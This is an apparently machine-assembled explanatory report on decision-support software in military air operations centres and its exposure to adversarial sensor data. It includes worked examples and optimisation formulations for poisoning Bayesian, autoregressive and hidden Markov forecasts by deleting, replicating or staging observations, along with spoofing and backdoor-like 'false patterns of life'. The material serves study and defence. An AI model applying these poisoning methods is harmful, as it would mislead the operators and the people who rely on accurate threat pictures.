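# Automated decision support in air operations centres and its robustness to adversarial sensor data

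## What an air operations centre decides, and where automated models enter

An air operations centre is the headquarters that plans, directs and monitors a commander's air operations. Its staff decide which aircraft fly where each day, follow the flights, and redirect them when something unexpected happens. Most of this work depends on sensor data such as radar returns, satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted signals. A decision-support model is software that turns such data into a forecast, a ranking or a recommended action. An opponent who knows that a centre relies on such a model has a reason to manipulate what the sensors pick up. Robustness is the degree to which the model's output, and the decisions based on it, remain sound despite that manipulation.

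The United States publishes its manuals for running air operations centres, including the rank of the officer in each position, but American officials say little about how the models in use work. Researchers have studied corrupted data mostly in mathematical models and on civilian datasets. An outsider can therefore describe how a centre is organised with some confidence, but has to infer from work done elsewhere how its software would behave if an adversary corrupted its data.

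### The daily cycle and the watch floor

In the American system, the centre works for the air component commander, the officer who directs the air forces of a joint campaign. The U.S. Air Force manual its staff follow, *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), gives a centre five divisions. Strategy turns the commander's aims into guidance, Combat Plans writes the orders for the next two days, and Combat Operations runs the current day's operations. An intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance division studies the enemy and plans where to point the sensors. Air Mobility handles transport, refuelling and medical evacuation.

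The centre's main product is the air tasking order, which assigns missions to units for a fixed period, normally 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's older doctrine document *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) divides the work into six stages. The commander sets objectives, planners develop targets and then match weapons and aircraft to them, the centre writes and sends out the order, units plan and fly their missions, and analysts assess the results. Producing one order usually takes 44 to 96 hours, because ground crews have to prepare aircraft and aircrews have to plan, and some aircrews fly in from distant airfields. Since a new order takes effect every day, about five are in progress at any time: one under assessment, one in the air, one in production, one in detailed planning and one at the objectives stage.

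Because of this overlap, the assessment of yesterday's strikes helps set the objectives for orders that won't be flown for days. An error in reading sensor data can therefore enter a plan early, which gives staff time to catch it but also time to base other plans on it.

Combat Operations has no such slack. Its defensive duty officers decide whether fighters need to intercept a threat, based on the commander's guidance, the engagement zones, and the fuel and weapons of the available aircraft. Technicians then send a scramble order (an order to take off at once) to the wing that owns the aircraft. A senior air defence officer ensures that enough fighters are on patrol and adjusts the readiness of those on the ground. Some of these decisions are made outside the headquarters. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025), subordinate radar units detect, track and identify aircraft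 and can issue scramble orders themselves, and the air defence commander may delegate to them the authority to engage.

On the offensive side, a dynamic targeting cell deals with targets that appear after the day's order has gone out. Its chief compares the reasonable courses of action and recommends one to the senior officers on the floor, who approve or refuse the engagement. The 2016 U.S. Air Force doctrine states that aircraft can hit such targets minutes after the information comes in, and it explicitly corrects the belief that a strike needs 72 to 96 hours' notice.

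### From a radar return to an order

When a radar picks up an echo, software links it with later echoes into a track, the record of one object such as an aircraft, a ship or a missile. Other sensors may be reporting the same object, so the track goes through two more operations, which the U.S. Air Force manual defines separately. Correlation matches the tracks on the display with the real contacts they represent. Fusion then adds any other information the centre has about the object. (Engineers often use "sensor fusion" for both together, meaning the combination of several sensors' reports into one estimate.) Software does most of this work, but people in a track management cell constantly check the picture for duplicates, false targets and conflicting identities, and they can create, merge or delete tracks by hand.

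The next step is identification. Friendly aircraft answer a coded radio query, and the centre's software can automatically match those answers with the call signs in the air tasking order. The order is therefore an input to the picture, and an error in it could cause a friendly flight to be mislabelled. An aircraft that fails to answer correctly is only a suspect. If intelligence reports disagree about what a target is, the senior intelligence duty officer has the authority to decide.

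The forecast covers what the object will do and whether more are coming. The manual relies mainly on people for this. The intelligence duty team supplies predictive analysis of the adversary, and the missile defence cell works with it to estimate which attacks to expect. The 2025 U.S. Air Force doctrine lists predictive modelling among the forms of human-machine teaming, but it describes AI fusion and analysis of data largely as a future possibility. There is less public evidence of software in routine use for forecasting than for any other step on this path.

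Software in use in 2026 proposes which aircraft and munition to send against each target, and officers approve, change or reject the proposal. Doctrine asks commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially in decisions about the use of force. It also asks airmen to train with their machines so that they develop some scepticism as well as trust.

### Advising, acting unless vetoed, acting alone

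When a model advises, nothing happens until a person accepts its output. When it acts unless vetoed, it goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it; officers describe that person as "on the loop". When it acts alone, the process has no human step.

A tool used by Air Force Special Operations Command is closest to the middle arrangement. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, described it to a Senate committee in May 2026 (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). During the American campaign against Iran, crews operating drones and manned aircraft near Iranian defences needed warnings that were held in Top Secret intelligence. Human operators took 20 to 30 minutes to get such a warning to a cockpit or ground control station. The tool converts the data to a lower classification and delivers it in two to three seconds, with "humans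 on the loop". Conley credited it with saving many aircraft. Nobody can properly assess a warning in three seconds, so the humans presumably supervise the process as a whole and can switch it off or correct it after some messages have gone through. The tool does not fire weapons, but a pilot who receives a warning is likely to change course.

The clearest published example of software that acts alone is a simulated air defence command in Das (2019), *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, which runs from radar track to weapon assignment without human intervention. Its long-range radar begins tracking at about 200 km. The command merges the radar tracks, ranks each target as a low, medium or high threat according to its range, speed, altitude, angle of approach, type and presumed intent, and then assigns weapons to maximise the value of the targets destroyed. Das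 wrote the ranking rules from expert judgment and tuned them in simulation. In the 500 evaluation runs, the software agent in charge of the radar never pursued two conflicting goals at once. This result is a check of internal consistency and provides little evidence that the threat rankings would be right against real aircraft, and even less that they would be right against an enemy who knew the rules.

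These labels fit individual steps better than whole systems. Software matches identification codes with call signs by itself within seconds, while in the same room a weapon recommendation needs a colonel's approval. By the time the colonel decides, software has already merged, labelled and filtered the picture the colonel relies on. A centre can therefore require a human decision for every use of force and still automate several of the steps before it.

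### Systems of 2026 and their inputs

The largest publicly known system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, drawing on the company's own demonstrations, reports that Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures mark possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another component recommends a weapons platform and a munition for each target. The director of the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency said in March 2026 that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One army corps reportedly used about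 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq campaign.

As publicly described, Maven belongs in the advising category. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts an official's demonstration in which the system turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available aircraft and weapons, and gave a commander options. Users can also question it in ordinary language through a large language model, a program that generates text. The public descriptions do not cover how Maven weighs conflicting sources, or whether it estimates an explicit probability of enemy action before making recommendations from its detections. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war with Iran.

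Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. In the spring of 2026, Tom's Hardware put the number of active users above 20,000. By September, a Pentagon official spoke of more than 100,000 personnel (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), though the two counts may not measure the same thing. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). He also wants to extend it to logistics, readiness and budgets (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). Consolidation plausibly makes work faster, but it also removes some of the separate systems that an officer could once have used to check an odd result.

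The Air Force's own programme, the Advanced Battle Management System, is less far along. It is a portfolio of projects for sharing data and speeding up command decisions. Its AI tools were only starting to reach operators in July 2026, and the service plans to move from prototypes to deployment in 2027 (Host, 2026, *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*). The programme's team also runs trials in which software proposes courses of action to battle managers, including the DASH wargames (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*) and the larger MASH experiment of May 2026. In September the Pentagon was still asking industry for software to fuse fragmentary sensor data on missile and space threats into a continuous picture, and it acknowledged that existing tools struggle to separate objects that fly close together and to keep their threat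 models up to date (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

A Brazilian system is much smaller and much better documented. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built this assistant for image analysts, who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures by comparing them with a long technical manual. It runs on a laptop-class computer without an internet connection, since classified images cannot leave the building. The program searches the manual for relevant passages, including machine-written captions of its diagrams, and gives the best five to a language model, which answers with references to the source. Analysts can also upload images. When a user marks an answer as bad and explains why, the explanation becomes a standing instruction for later answers.

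In the pilot, four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, two officers and two enlisted, answered ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas with the manual open. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, in times from 15 to 42 minutes. The researchers also ran three language models on the same test, and their preferred configuration scored 8 in 7.1 minutes.

This matches only the lowest of the analysts' scores, which averaged 9.5, though the paper's abstract presents it as matching the human score. The model took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to justify its answers, which an analyst would need in order to check them, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. A smaller model went from 5 correct answers to 7 when it no longer had to explain them. The analysts rated the mental demand of writing a target report by hand at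 6 out of 7, but they never used the assistant, so the study doesn't show whether it would make the job easier. Dantas and colleagues call the work a feasibility pilot, which seems right, but results from serving military analysts are rare in this field.

### The probabilities behind a decision

None of these systems has published equations. Research on corrupted data mostly assumes a model that uses explicit probabilities, and an invented example is enough to show how such a model works.

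A defensive duty officer must decide whether to launch a patrol against a possible air raid. Before any report comes in, the probability of a raid is 0.2. Three sensors watch the area, each reporting either "high activity" or "low activity". Each reports high with probability 0.8 if a raid is coming and 0.2 if not. The sensors' reports are independent of one another given whether a raid is coming. Launching the patrol incurs a loss of 1 unit, and failing to launch against a real raid incurs a loss of 10.

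The 0.2 is the **prior**, the probability a model gives to something unknown before it sees the data:

P(raid) = 0.2

Bayesian threat assessment needs prior probabilities, which usually come from past frequencies or expert judgment, and in war both may be poor. Das raised this difficulty and used hand-written rules instead. Users of Das's simulation still had to enter a "conflict level" from 0 (peace) to 1 (full-scale war), which partly serves as a prior.

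The **posterior** is the probability after the data have come in. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(raid | reports) = P(reports | raid) × P(raid) / P(reports)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose two sensors report high and one reports low. The probability of these reports is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if there is a raid and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if there is not. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.2 × 0.128 = 0.0256 for a raid and 0.8 × 0.032 = 0.0256 for no raid. These are equal, so the posterior probability of a raid is 0.5.

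A model can also forecast its own next observation. The **predictive distribution** averages over what the model does not know:

P(next report | reports so far) = Σ P(next report | state) × P(state | reports so far)

The sum runs over the possible states, here "raid" and "no raid". After two high reports, and before the third sensor reports, the probability of a raid is 0.8. The model then assigns another high report a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The low report that arrives instead had a probability of 0.32, so it is only mildly surprising.

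So far the raid is either coming or not, and the truth stays put while the reports arrive. In a **hidden Markov model** the unseen state can change between observations, with fixed probabilities, and each observation is a noisy sign of the state at that moment. The model repeats one update each time a report comes in:

P(state now | all reports) ∝ P(new report | state now) × Σ P(state now | state before) × P(state before | earlier reports)

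The sum covers the possible earlier states, and the sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose that each hour the situation stays the same with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1, and that two high reports have put the probability of a raid at 0.8. An hour later, before any new report, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A low report then reduces it to about 0.42, compared with 0.5 in the fixed-state model, because the older reports now count for less.

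A probability does not yet tell the officer what to do. For that the model needs the **expected utility** of each action, its value averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | reports) × U(action, outcome)

Costs count as negative utilities. Launching has an expected utility of −1 whatever happens, on the simplifying assumption that a patrol in the air prevents the whole loss. Staying on the ground has an expected utility of −10 × P(raid | reports). The centre should therefore launch whenever the probability of a raid exceeds 0.1. With two high reports and one low, the comparison is −1 against −5, and the patrol takes off. The full set of cases, with the state fixed, is short:

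| High reports out of three | Probability of a raid | Expected utility of staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | −9.4 | launch |
| 2 | 0.50 | −5.0 | launch |
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.6 | stay |
| 0 | 0.004 | −0.04 | stay |

With no reports, the officer would launch the patrol, because the prior of 0.2 exceeds the threshold of 0.1. The patrol stays on the ground only if at least two of the three sensors give low reports.

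## What counts as adversarial sensor data

In the patrol example, an opponent who is planning a raid wants at least two of the three sensors to report low activity. Each sensor misses a real raid with probability 0.2, so two or more miss it by chance with probability 0.104, or about one raid in ten. If the opponent can make one sensor report low whenever a raid is coming, the patrol takes off only if both of the others report high, and the probability that it stays on the ground rises to 0.36. A low report from the affected sensor still looks the same as a chance miss.

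Adversarial sensor data is data that an opponent has shaped to mislead whoever uses it. The definition depends on an error's source and purpose, not its size. Noise is the scatter that the model already allows for, here the 0.2. A failed sensor, such as a receiver stuck on "low", can send the same run of wrong reports as a manipulated one, but it is as likely to fail in a quiet week as before a raid. When the environment changes, the sensor still works but the model's numbers are out of date. For example, if an airline opens a route through the area, high reports become more common on days without a raid. Errors caused by an opponent tend to come when they do the most damage, so peacetime error rates are a poor guide to them.

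The American standards institute NIST (2025) leaves accidental faults out of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A watch floor can't exclude them, because its officers have to act on the reports before anyone knows whether the cause was a loose cable or an enemy.

### Routes, operations and knowledge

An opponent can corrupt data at four points on its way to the model. Authentication uses cryptography to check that a message came from a known device and that nobody has changed it since, but it helps at only some of these points.

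| Route | What the opponent changes | Example | Does authentication help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | What there is to measure | A dummy launcher in a field | No |
| Sensor | How the device measures | A shifted calibration | No, the device signs its own wrong reading |
| Data link | The message on its way | A forged track report | Usually |
| Stored data | The records a model learns from or looks up | False entries in a training archive | Only against changes made after signing |

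There is no sharp boundary between the scene and the sensor. Someone who warms the air around a thermometer has changed the scene, but only the few centimetres of it that the thermometer measures. In practice, the physical scene is distinct because an opponent can use it without breaking into anything. According to a Georgetown University paper cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of an Air Force conference, some attacks need no access to the victim's network because the attacker can poison the data that the system is collecting.

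Whatever the route, the opponent can do four things to a set of observations: alter one, add one, delete one, or replicate one so that it counts more than once. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, show how much an attacker can do with only deletion and replication. Their attacker gives each true observation a whole-number weight w. A weight of 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone, and 3 makes the model count it three times. In the patrol example the corrupted posterior is then

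P(raid | reports, w) ∝ P(raid) × Π P(report i | raid)^wᵢ

where Π means that we multiply over all the reports. To stay hidden, the attacker accepts a limit on the total number of deletions and extra copies, and another on the weight of any single observation.

Two high reports and one low gave a posterior of 0.5. If the opponent deletes one of the high reports and gets the low one counted twice, the posterior falls to 0.06 and the patrol stays on the ground, although every report in the file is genuine. Changing one high report to a low one has the same effect but requires a forgery. People in a track management cell who look for duplicates by hand might catch the copy, but they would have a harder time noticing the deletion. Carreau and colleagues worked with statistical models and tested the attack outside any military system.

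Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Carreau and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the form of the model and the data it uses, a grey-box attacker as one who knows part of this, and a black-box attacker as one who knows none of it. NIST's definition allows a black-box attacker to submit queries to the model and see its predictions. Nobody outside an air operations centre can query its software that way, but an opponent can fly towards a border and watch whether fighters take off.

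White-box attacks are the natural worst case in mathematical analysis, but they are probably too pessimistic for a centre with secret sensors, since the attacker would have to know even the reports that the attack leaves unchanged. Real opponents are more likely to be grey-box attackers, who can read the published manuals but would need espionage to learn the model's parameters.

### Why poisoning and evasion blur in a forecast

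NIST distinguishes poisoning from evasion by when the attack happens. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens during deployment, when the attacker modifies an input so that the trained model gets it wrong. The distinction works well for an image classifier because pictures change the classifier only during training.

A forecasting model that updates with every report has no such dividing line. In the hidden Markov model of the patrol example, the two o'clock report affects both the two o'clock forecast and the belief from which the three o'clock forecast starts. If the probability of a raid is 0.74 before the report, a high report raises it to 0.92. If the opponent changes that report to a low one, the probability drops to 0.42 instead. An unaltered high report an hour later then brings the probability to 0.75, when it would otherwise have been 0.95. The model's parameters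 (0.8 and 0.2 for the sensors, 0.9 and 0.1 for the changes of state) stay the same throughout.

The literature uses "poisoning" and "evasion" loosely. Carreau and colleagues define poisoning as corruption of the learning process, but in their formulation the defender may be learning about any unknown quantity. That could be an ordinary parameter, such as a sensor's error rate, or whether a raid is coming. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) uses "poisoning" for attacks that aim to change which action a Bayesian decision-maker takes. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), which a U.S. Air Force research programme helped to fund, uses "evasion" for attacks on closely related models.

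*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) uses "data poisoning" to mean the manipulation of training datasets, ready-made models and the knowledge stores that software consults. This excludes tampering with a live radar feed. It would cover a doctored page in the technical manual that the Brazilian image analysts' assistant searches, even though no sensor is involved.

In forecasting, it is useful to classify adversarial data by how long the corruption lasts. Data that have a lasting effect on a model's estimates are poisoning, whether or not the model's parameters change, while an altered input that affects only one prediction is evasion. The same object can be both, as when a dummy launcher appears in a single satellite picture. It is evasion for the image-recognition model, and becomes poisoning once the label "launcher" enters a running estimate of enemy strength.

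### Decoys, feints, silence and staged routine

*Operations in deception* (Simpson, 2020), an essay on the Australian defence website The Forge, treats military deception as an attack on an enemy's data. The target is a "sensing grid", a network of learning algorithms that fuses all available sources, predicts its opponent's next move and recommends a response. The essay is an argument without experimental evidence, but it is useful for defining adversarial sensor data because several of the tactics it describes involve no false data.

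An image of the dummy launcher counts as adversarial data, even though the camera measures the launcher correctly, because the opponent built it so that an accurate picture would lead to a false label. The error occurs when software or an analyst mislabels the object. A definition that required a false measurement would exclude nearly every decoy.

Real aircraft flown only to mislead are harder to classify. Suppose a squadron flies towards the northern border so that the defenders look north. Its recorded position and identification are correct, and the defenders are wrong only about its purpose. In Simpson's example, if the enemy's model treats a jump in daily transport flights as a sign of attack, a planner who knew the threshold could keep the flights below it. Both cases count under the definition because someone arranged the flights to mislead. The same flights made for training would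 not count, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two. This makes it difficult to write a detector, but counting only false records would be worse, because true records can mislead a model just as badly.

ICAO (2026), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, distinguishes jamming of satellite navigation, which stops receivers from picking up the satellites, from spoofing, which broadcasts imitation signals that make avionics calculate a wrong position. Spoofing plainly produces adversarial data, but it isn't obvious that jamming does, because a missing signal may have no content for an opponent to shape.

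In the patrol example, the effect of jamming depends on which sensors the opponent jams. If the opponent jams all three, the probability of a raid stays at the prior of 0.2 and the patrol takes off. If the opponent jams only the two that would have reported high, the remaining low report brings the probability down to 0.06 and the patrol stays on the ground. Missing reports are misleading when the opponent chooses which ones to block and the model treats the gaps as accidental. A better model would treat "jammed" as a separate kind of report, which is probably more common before a raid than on an ordinary day.

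In the last case, an opponent flies large formations near the border every week for months without attacking, until a model that learns continuously treats them as normal. Simpson calls these "false patterns of life". Suppose the staged flights raise the share of high reports on days without a raid from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as on days with one. Before the flights, three high reports raised the probability of a raid from 0.2 to 0.94. Once the model learns the new rate, they leave it at 0.2. The patrol would still take off because a missed raid would do so much harm, but the sensor reports would no longer affect that decision, even though the opponent never tampered with the sensors.

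Every record in that history was true, including the note that no attack followed. The scheme resembles what NIST calls a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later uses it to fool the trained model. Hershkovitz describes the general form as dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or a particular trigger.

The opponent may benefit from bad data without staging anything. Simpson points out that nobody has real data on future wars, so designers will train a sensing grid largely on simulations built from intelligence assessments. A side with false beliefs about its opponent will therefore poison its own data. Simpson expects the opponent's advantage to fade once the fighting starts and the system learns from its mistakes.

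Authentication does not stop any of these methods. The camera that photographs the dummy launcher is genuine, and its picture arrives unchanged. The radar track of the squadron also passes every check. A jammed sensor sends nothing to verify. Numbering its messages would reveal that some are missing, but not what they contained. The archive of staged flights consists entirely of valid records from trusted sensors.

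An opponent can also gain from an attack that the defenders discover. For Simpson, the main aim is to make the enemy lose trust in its own system, and he thinks one successful deception might be enough to damage that trust for good. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the U.S. Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, had a similar worry. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes her as warning that "we're kind of dead in the water" if an adversary manages to "inject uncertainty" into any part of the process.

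### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

A well-documented recent case of suspected sensor tampering is civilian, and the apparent motive was to win a bet. The automatic weather station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden jumps of about 4 and 5°C on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. On the second evening, the recorded temperature was falling from an afternoon high of 18.8°C when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to the station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used only this station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Bets for the two days totalled about $1.4 million.

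NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader staked $119 on the second day and made a $21,398 profit. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News (2026) that it had based the complaint on sensor data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments".

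The readings, the bets and the complaint are therefore established, and the evidence for tampering is strong, but the method is unknown. The hairdryer in many retellings comes from speculation on a weather forum, and Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, noted that nobody had confirmed the cause. Nobody has publicly shown that the winning trader was involved, and there has been no reliable report of a charge.

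If someone tampered with the thermometer, they needed very little knowledge, because Polymarket's published rule showed that this one instrument decided the outcome. Outsiders caught the anomaly quickly. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather firm and watches the station for insurance contracts, noticed that the humidity had plunged as the temperature rose. Volunteers from the climate association Infoclimat also flagged the first spike, but a second came nine days later. Polymarket then switched to the station at Le Bourget airport, so it still relies on a single station. Pilots and air traffic controllers were also using weather data from the station at Charles de Gaulle. Data altered to mislead one user can therefore reach others the attacker never considered.

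### False positions and borrowed identities

False aircraft positions concern an air operations centre more directly than false temperatures do. Most airliners determine their position by satellite navigation and broadcast it through a system called ADS-B, which anyone with a receiver can pick up. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces evidence from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden that a transmitter at Rostov in southern Russia spoofed 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025. Those aircraft broadcast more than 21,000 false positions, which traced a circle around Rostov.

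Interference of all kinds, including jamming, affected 7.5% of flights in the six states' region in May 2024 and 27.4% in April 2025. The affected states triangulated the interfering signals, and a board of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, concluded that they came from Russian territory. Russia did not answer ICAO's letter within the 30-day deadline. ICAO's assembly then condemned the interference by a large majority, according to Reuters' *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025).

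The purpose is less clear. The transmitters may well protect Russian sites against drones and missiles, in which case the airliners were not the target. Signing the broadcasts would not have helped, because the aircraft really did send those positions. The check would have to be on the satellite signals themselves. The ICAO paper also warns that the effects can last until an aircraft reaches its destination, long after it has left the area. False input also has effects that outlast the attack in the hidden Markov model.

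Adversarial sensor data can include false aircraft identities, as in a military case analysed by Reuters (2026). An aircraft with the call sign YILO4200, which analysts identify as a large Chinese military drone, made at least 23 flights, most of them over the South China Sea, while its transponder sent the registration codes of other aircraft. It most often used the code of a Belarusian cargo plane, but also used that of a British Typhoon fighter. On one flight in August 2025, it began as the Typhoon and switched to three other identities within about 20 minutes. On another flight, in November, the real cargo plane took off near Belarus while the drone was using its code.

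Flight-tracking data show that the flights transmitted false codes, and the tracking company Flightradar24 doubts that this was a programming mistake. The analysts interpret the flights as rehearsals of deception for an invasion of Taiwan; China's defence ministry did not answer questions about them. The analysts and diplomats whom Reuters interviewed thought the disguise was unlikely to fool military radar fully but could waste time and cause confusion in a conflict. Authentication would help here because the codes are public and a transponder can send any of them, whereas a signed code would be much harder for another aircraft to use. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing had earlier accused American military aircraft of using false identities at least 100 times in a single year.

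## How corrupted observations move a forecast

A false report changes a forecast through the calculations of the model that receives it. Researchers have developed attacks on three kinds of forecasting model: autoregressive models, which forecast from a weighted sum of recent values; hidden Markov models, like the one in the patrol example; and large neural networks trained on years of records. An air operations centre could plausibly use any of them. None of the measurements below comes from military data.

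### Weighted sums of recent values

An autoregressive model multiplies the last few values of a series by fixed weights and adds up the results to get the next value. To look further ahead, it treats its own forecast as data and repeats the sum. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, illustrate this with a model that has two weights:

next value = 0.5 × latest value − 0.6 × value before that

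Suppose the series is the daily amount of flying near a border, measured as a difference from the usual level. Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2. The forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, and the forecast for Thursday is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1.

If an opponent gets Tuesday recorded as 3, Wednesday's forecast rises to 0.9 and Thursday's falls to 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.35. The extra unit reaches Thursday by two paths. It counts directly, with a weight of −0.6, and it counts again through Wednesday's inflated forecast, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The net effect is −0.35. The same calculation gives the effect of one extra unit on every forecast up to Friday:

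| One extra unit on | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.21 |
| Tuesday | +0.50 | −0.35 | −0.475 |

An opponent who wants a high forecast for Friday should therefore lower Tuesday's record. If the opponent can shift each record by at most 0.5, the best attack raises Monday's and lowers Tuesday's, which moves Friday's forecast from −0.74 to −0.40. Raising both records would lower the forecast to −0.87.

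Alfeld and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change δ to the past values x that solves

minimise loss(forecast(x + δ) − target) + effort(δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ β

The loss measures how far the forecasts are from the ones the attacker wants, and it can give some days more weight than others. The attack's effort can't exceed β. Since the forecasts change in proportion to δ, a squared loss makes the attacker's problem a standard one that ordinary software can solve.

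The constraints depend on who the attacker is. The owner of a network of hijacked computers can add a limited number of false visits to a website each day but can't remove real ones. A paper mill that wants to mislead an electricity forecaster can raise or lower its own consumption, but this costs money. Some target forecasts are impossible however much the attacker changes the observations. The example model can never forecast 1, 10 and 10 for the three days, because if it forecasts 1 and 10 for the first two, its forecast for Friday has to be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4.

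Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, using a model with five weights. The attacker had a total budget of 0.1, in the units of the price, and could only raise past values. When the goal was two peaks of 0.15 in the forecast, the attacker produced both. When the goal was two dips of the same size, the attacker did well on the later dip but worse on the earlier one, because the attack needed for it would have broken the constraints.

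In a separate test on 1,000 random models, the calculated attack clearly beat the best of 100 random changes. It also beat a greedy attacker, who altered the latest value first and worked backwards. An ordinary fault would therefore usually do less harm than a planned attack of the same size.

The attacker has to know the weights, but can sometimes work them out from published forecasts. Someone who knows that the example model has two weights, that Tuesday's value was 2, and that the forecasts were 0.4, −1 and −0.74 can find both weights by solving two equations. An air operations centre doesn't publish its forecasts, unlike market analysts and weather services.

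Alfeld's attacker also sees every past value before deciding what to change, like an accountant rewriting last month's books. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, drop this assumption. Their attacker acts step by step, without knowing what comes next, and changes the world instead of the record:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …, u(t) + w(t))

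Here w is ordinary random variation and u is the attacker's push. The attacker looks for a rule that chooses each push from what has happened so far and keeps the expected value of this sum as low as possible:

Σ weight × (forecast − target)² + λ × Σ u(t)²

A large λ penalises pushing heavily. Control engineers often solve problems of this form, for example to keep an aircraft on course with small rudder movements. If the world follows a linear rule, their standard method, the linear quadratic regulator, gives a formula for the best push at each step. If it doesn't, the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, looks at the result and plans again. An attacker who doesn't know the rules first watches without interfering and estimates them from what happens and from the forecasts.

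In this version of the attack, the sensors work perfectly and every record is true, so it fits staged flights near a border better than forgery. An attacker who starts without knowing the rules still needs to see the forecasts.

Ekin and Garega (2023), in *Command and control with poisoned temporal batch data*, apply this line of work to joint all-domain command and control, the American effort to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. They use adversarial risk analysis, which analyses one party's decisions by assigning probabilities to the opponent's choices. Here that party is the attacker, who has incomplete information about the forecaster and alters a batch of past data before it enters an autoregressive model.

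Ekin and Garega found the forecasts vulnerable and discussed possible defences, but their abstract gives no figures and mentions no military dataset. *Adversarial Forecasting Through Adversarial Risk Analysis Within a DDDAS Framework* (Ekin, Naveiro and Camacho Rodriguez, 2024) demonstrates the same approach on electricity demand, with U.S. Air Force funding.

### Belief in a hidden state

Analysts use a hidden Markov model in three ways. Filtering, the hourly update in the patrol example, gives the probability of each state now. Smoothing gives the probability of each state at an earlier hour, taking into account the observations that have come in since. Decoding gives the single most probable sequence of states.

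One false report can corrupt all three. Suppose that in the hourly version of the patrol example, the prior is 0.2 and a single sensor reports low, high and high over three hours. The opponent then changes the last report to low.

| | True reports: low, high, high | Altered reports: low, high, low |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: probability of a raid in hour 3 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Forecast: probability of a raid in hour 4 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
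| Smoothing: probability of a raid in hour 2 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Decoding: most probable sequence | no raid, raid, raid | no raid throughout |

The opponent did not alter the report for hour 2, but the estimate for that hour falls from 0.66 to 0.20 because smoothing uses later reports to revise earlier estimates. An analyst who reviews the record would get a false history as well as a false forecast. The patrol still takes off because 0.16 is above the threshold of 0.1. An attacker who wants to keep it on the ground has to target the decision itself, as in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*.

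*Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on filtering, smoothing and decoding. It lists target detection and the prediction of international crises among the uses of hidden Markov models that someone might attack. The attacker has broken into the victim's information system or controls the data going into it, sees a complete batch of observations, and can try to replace any of them.

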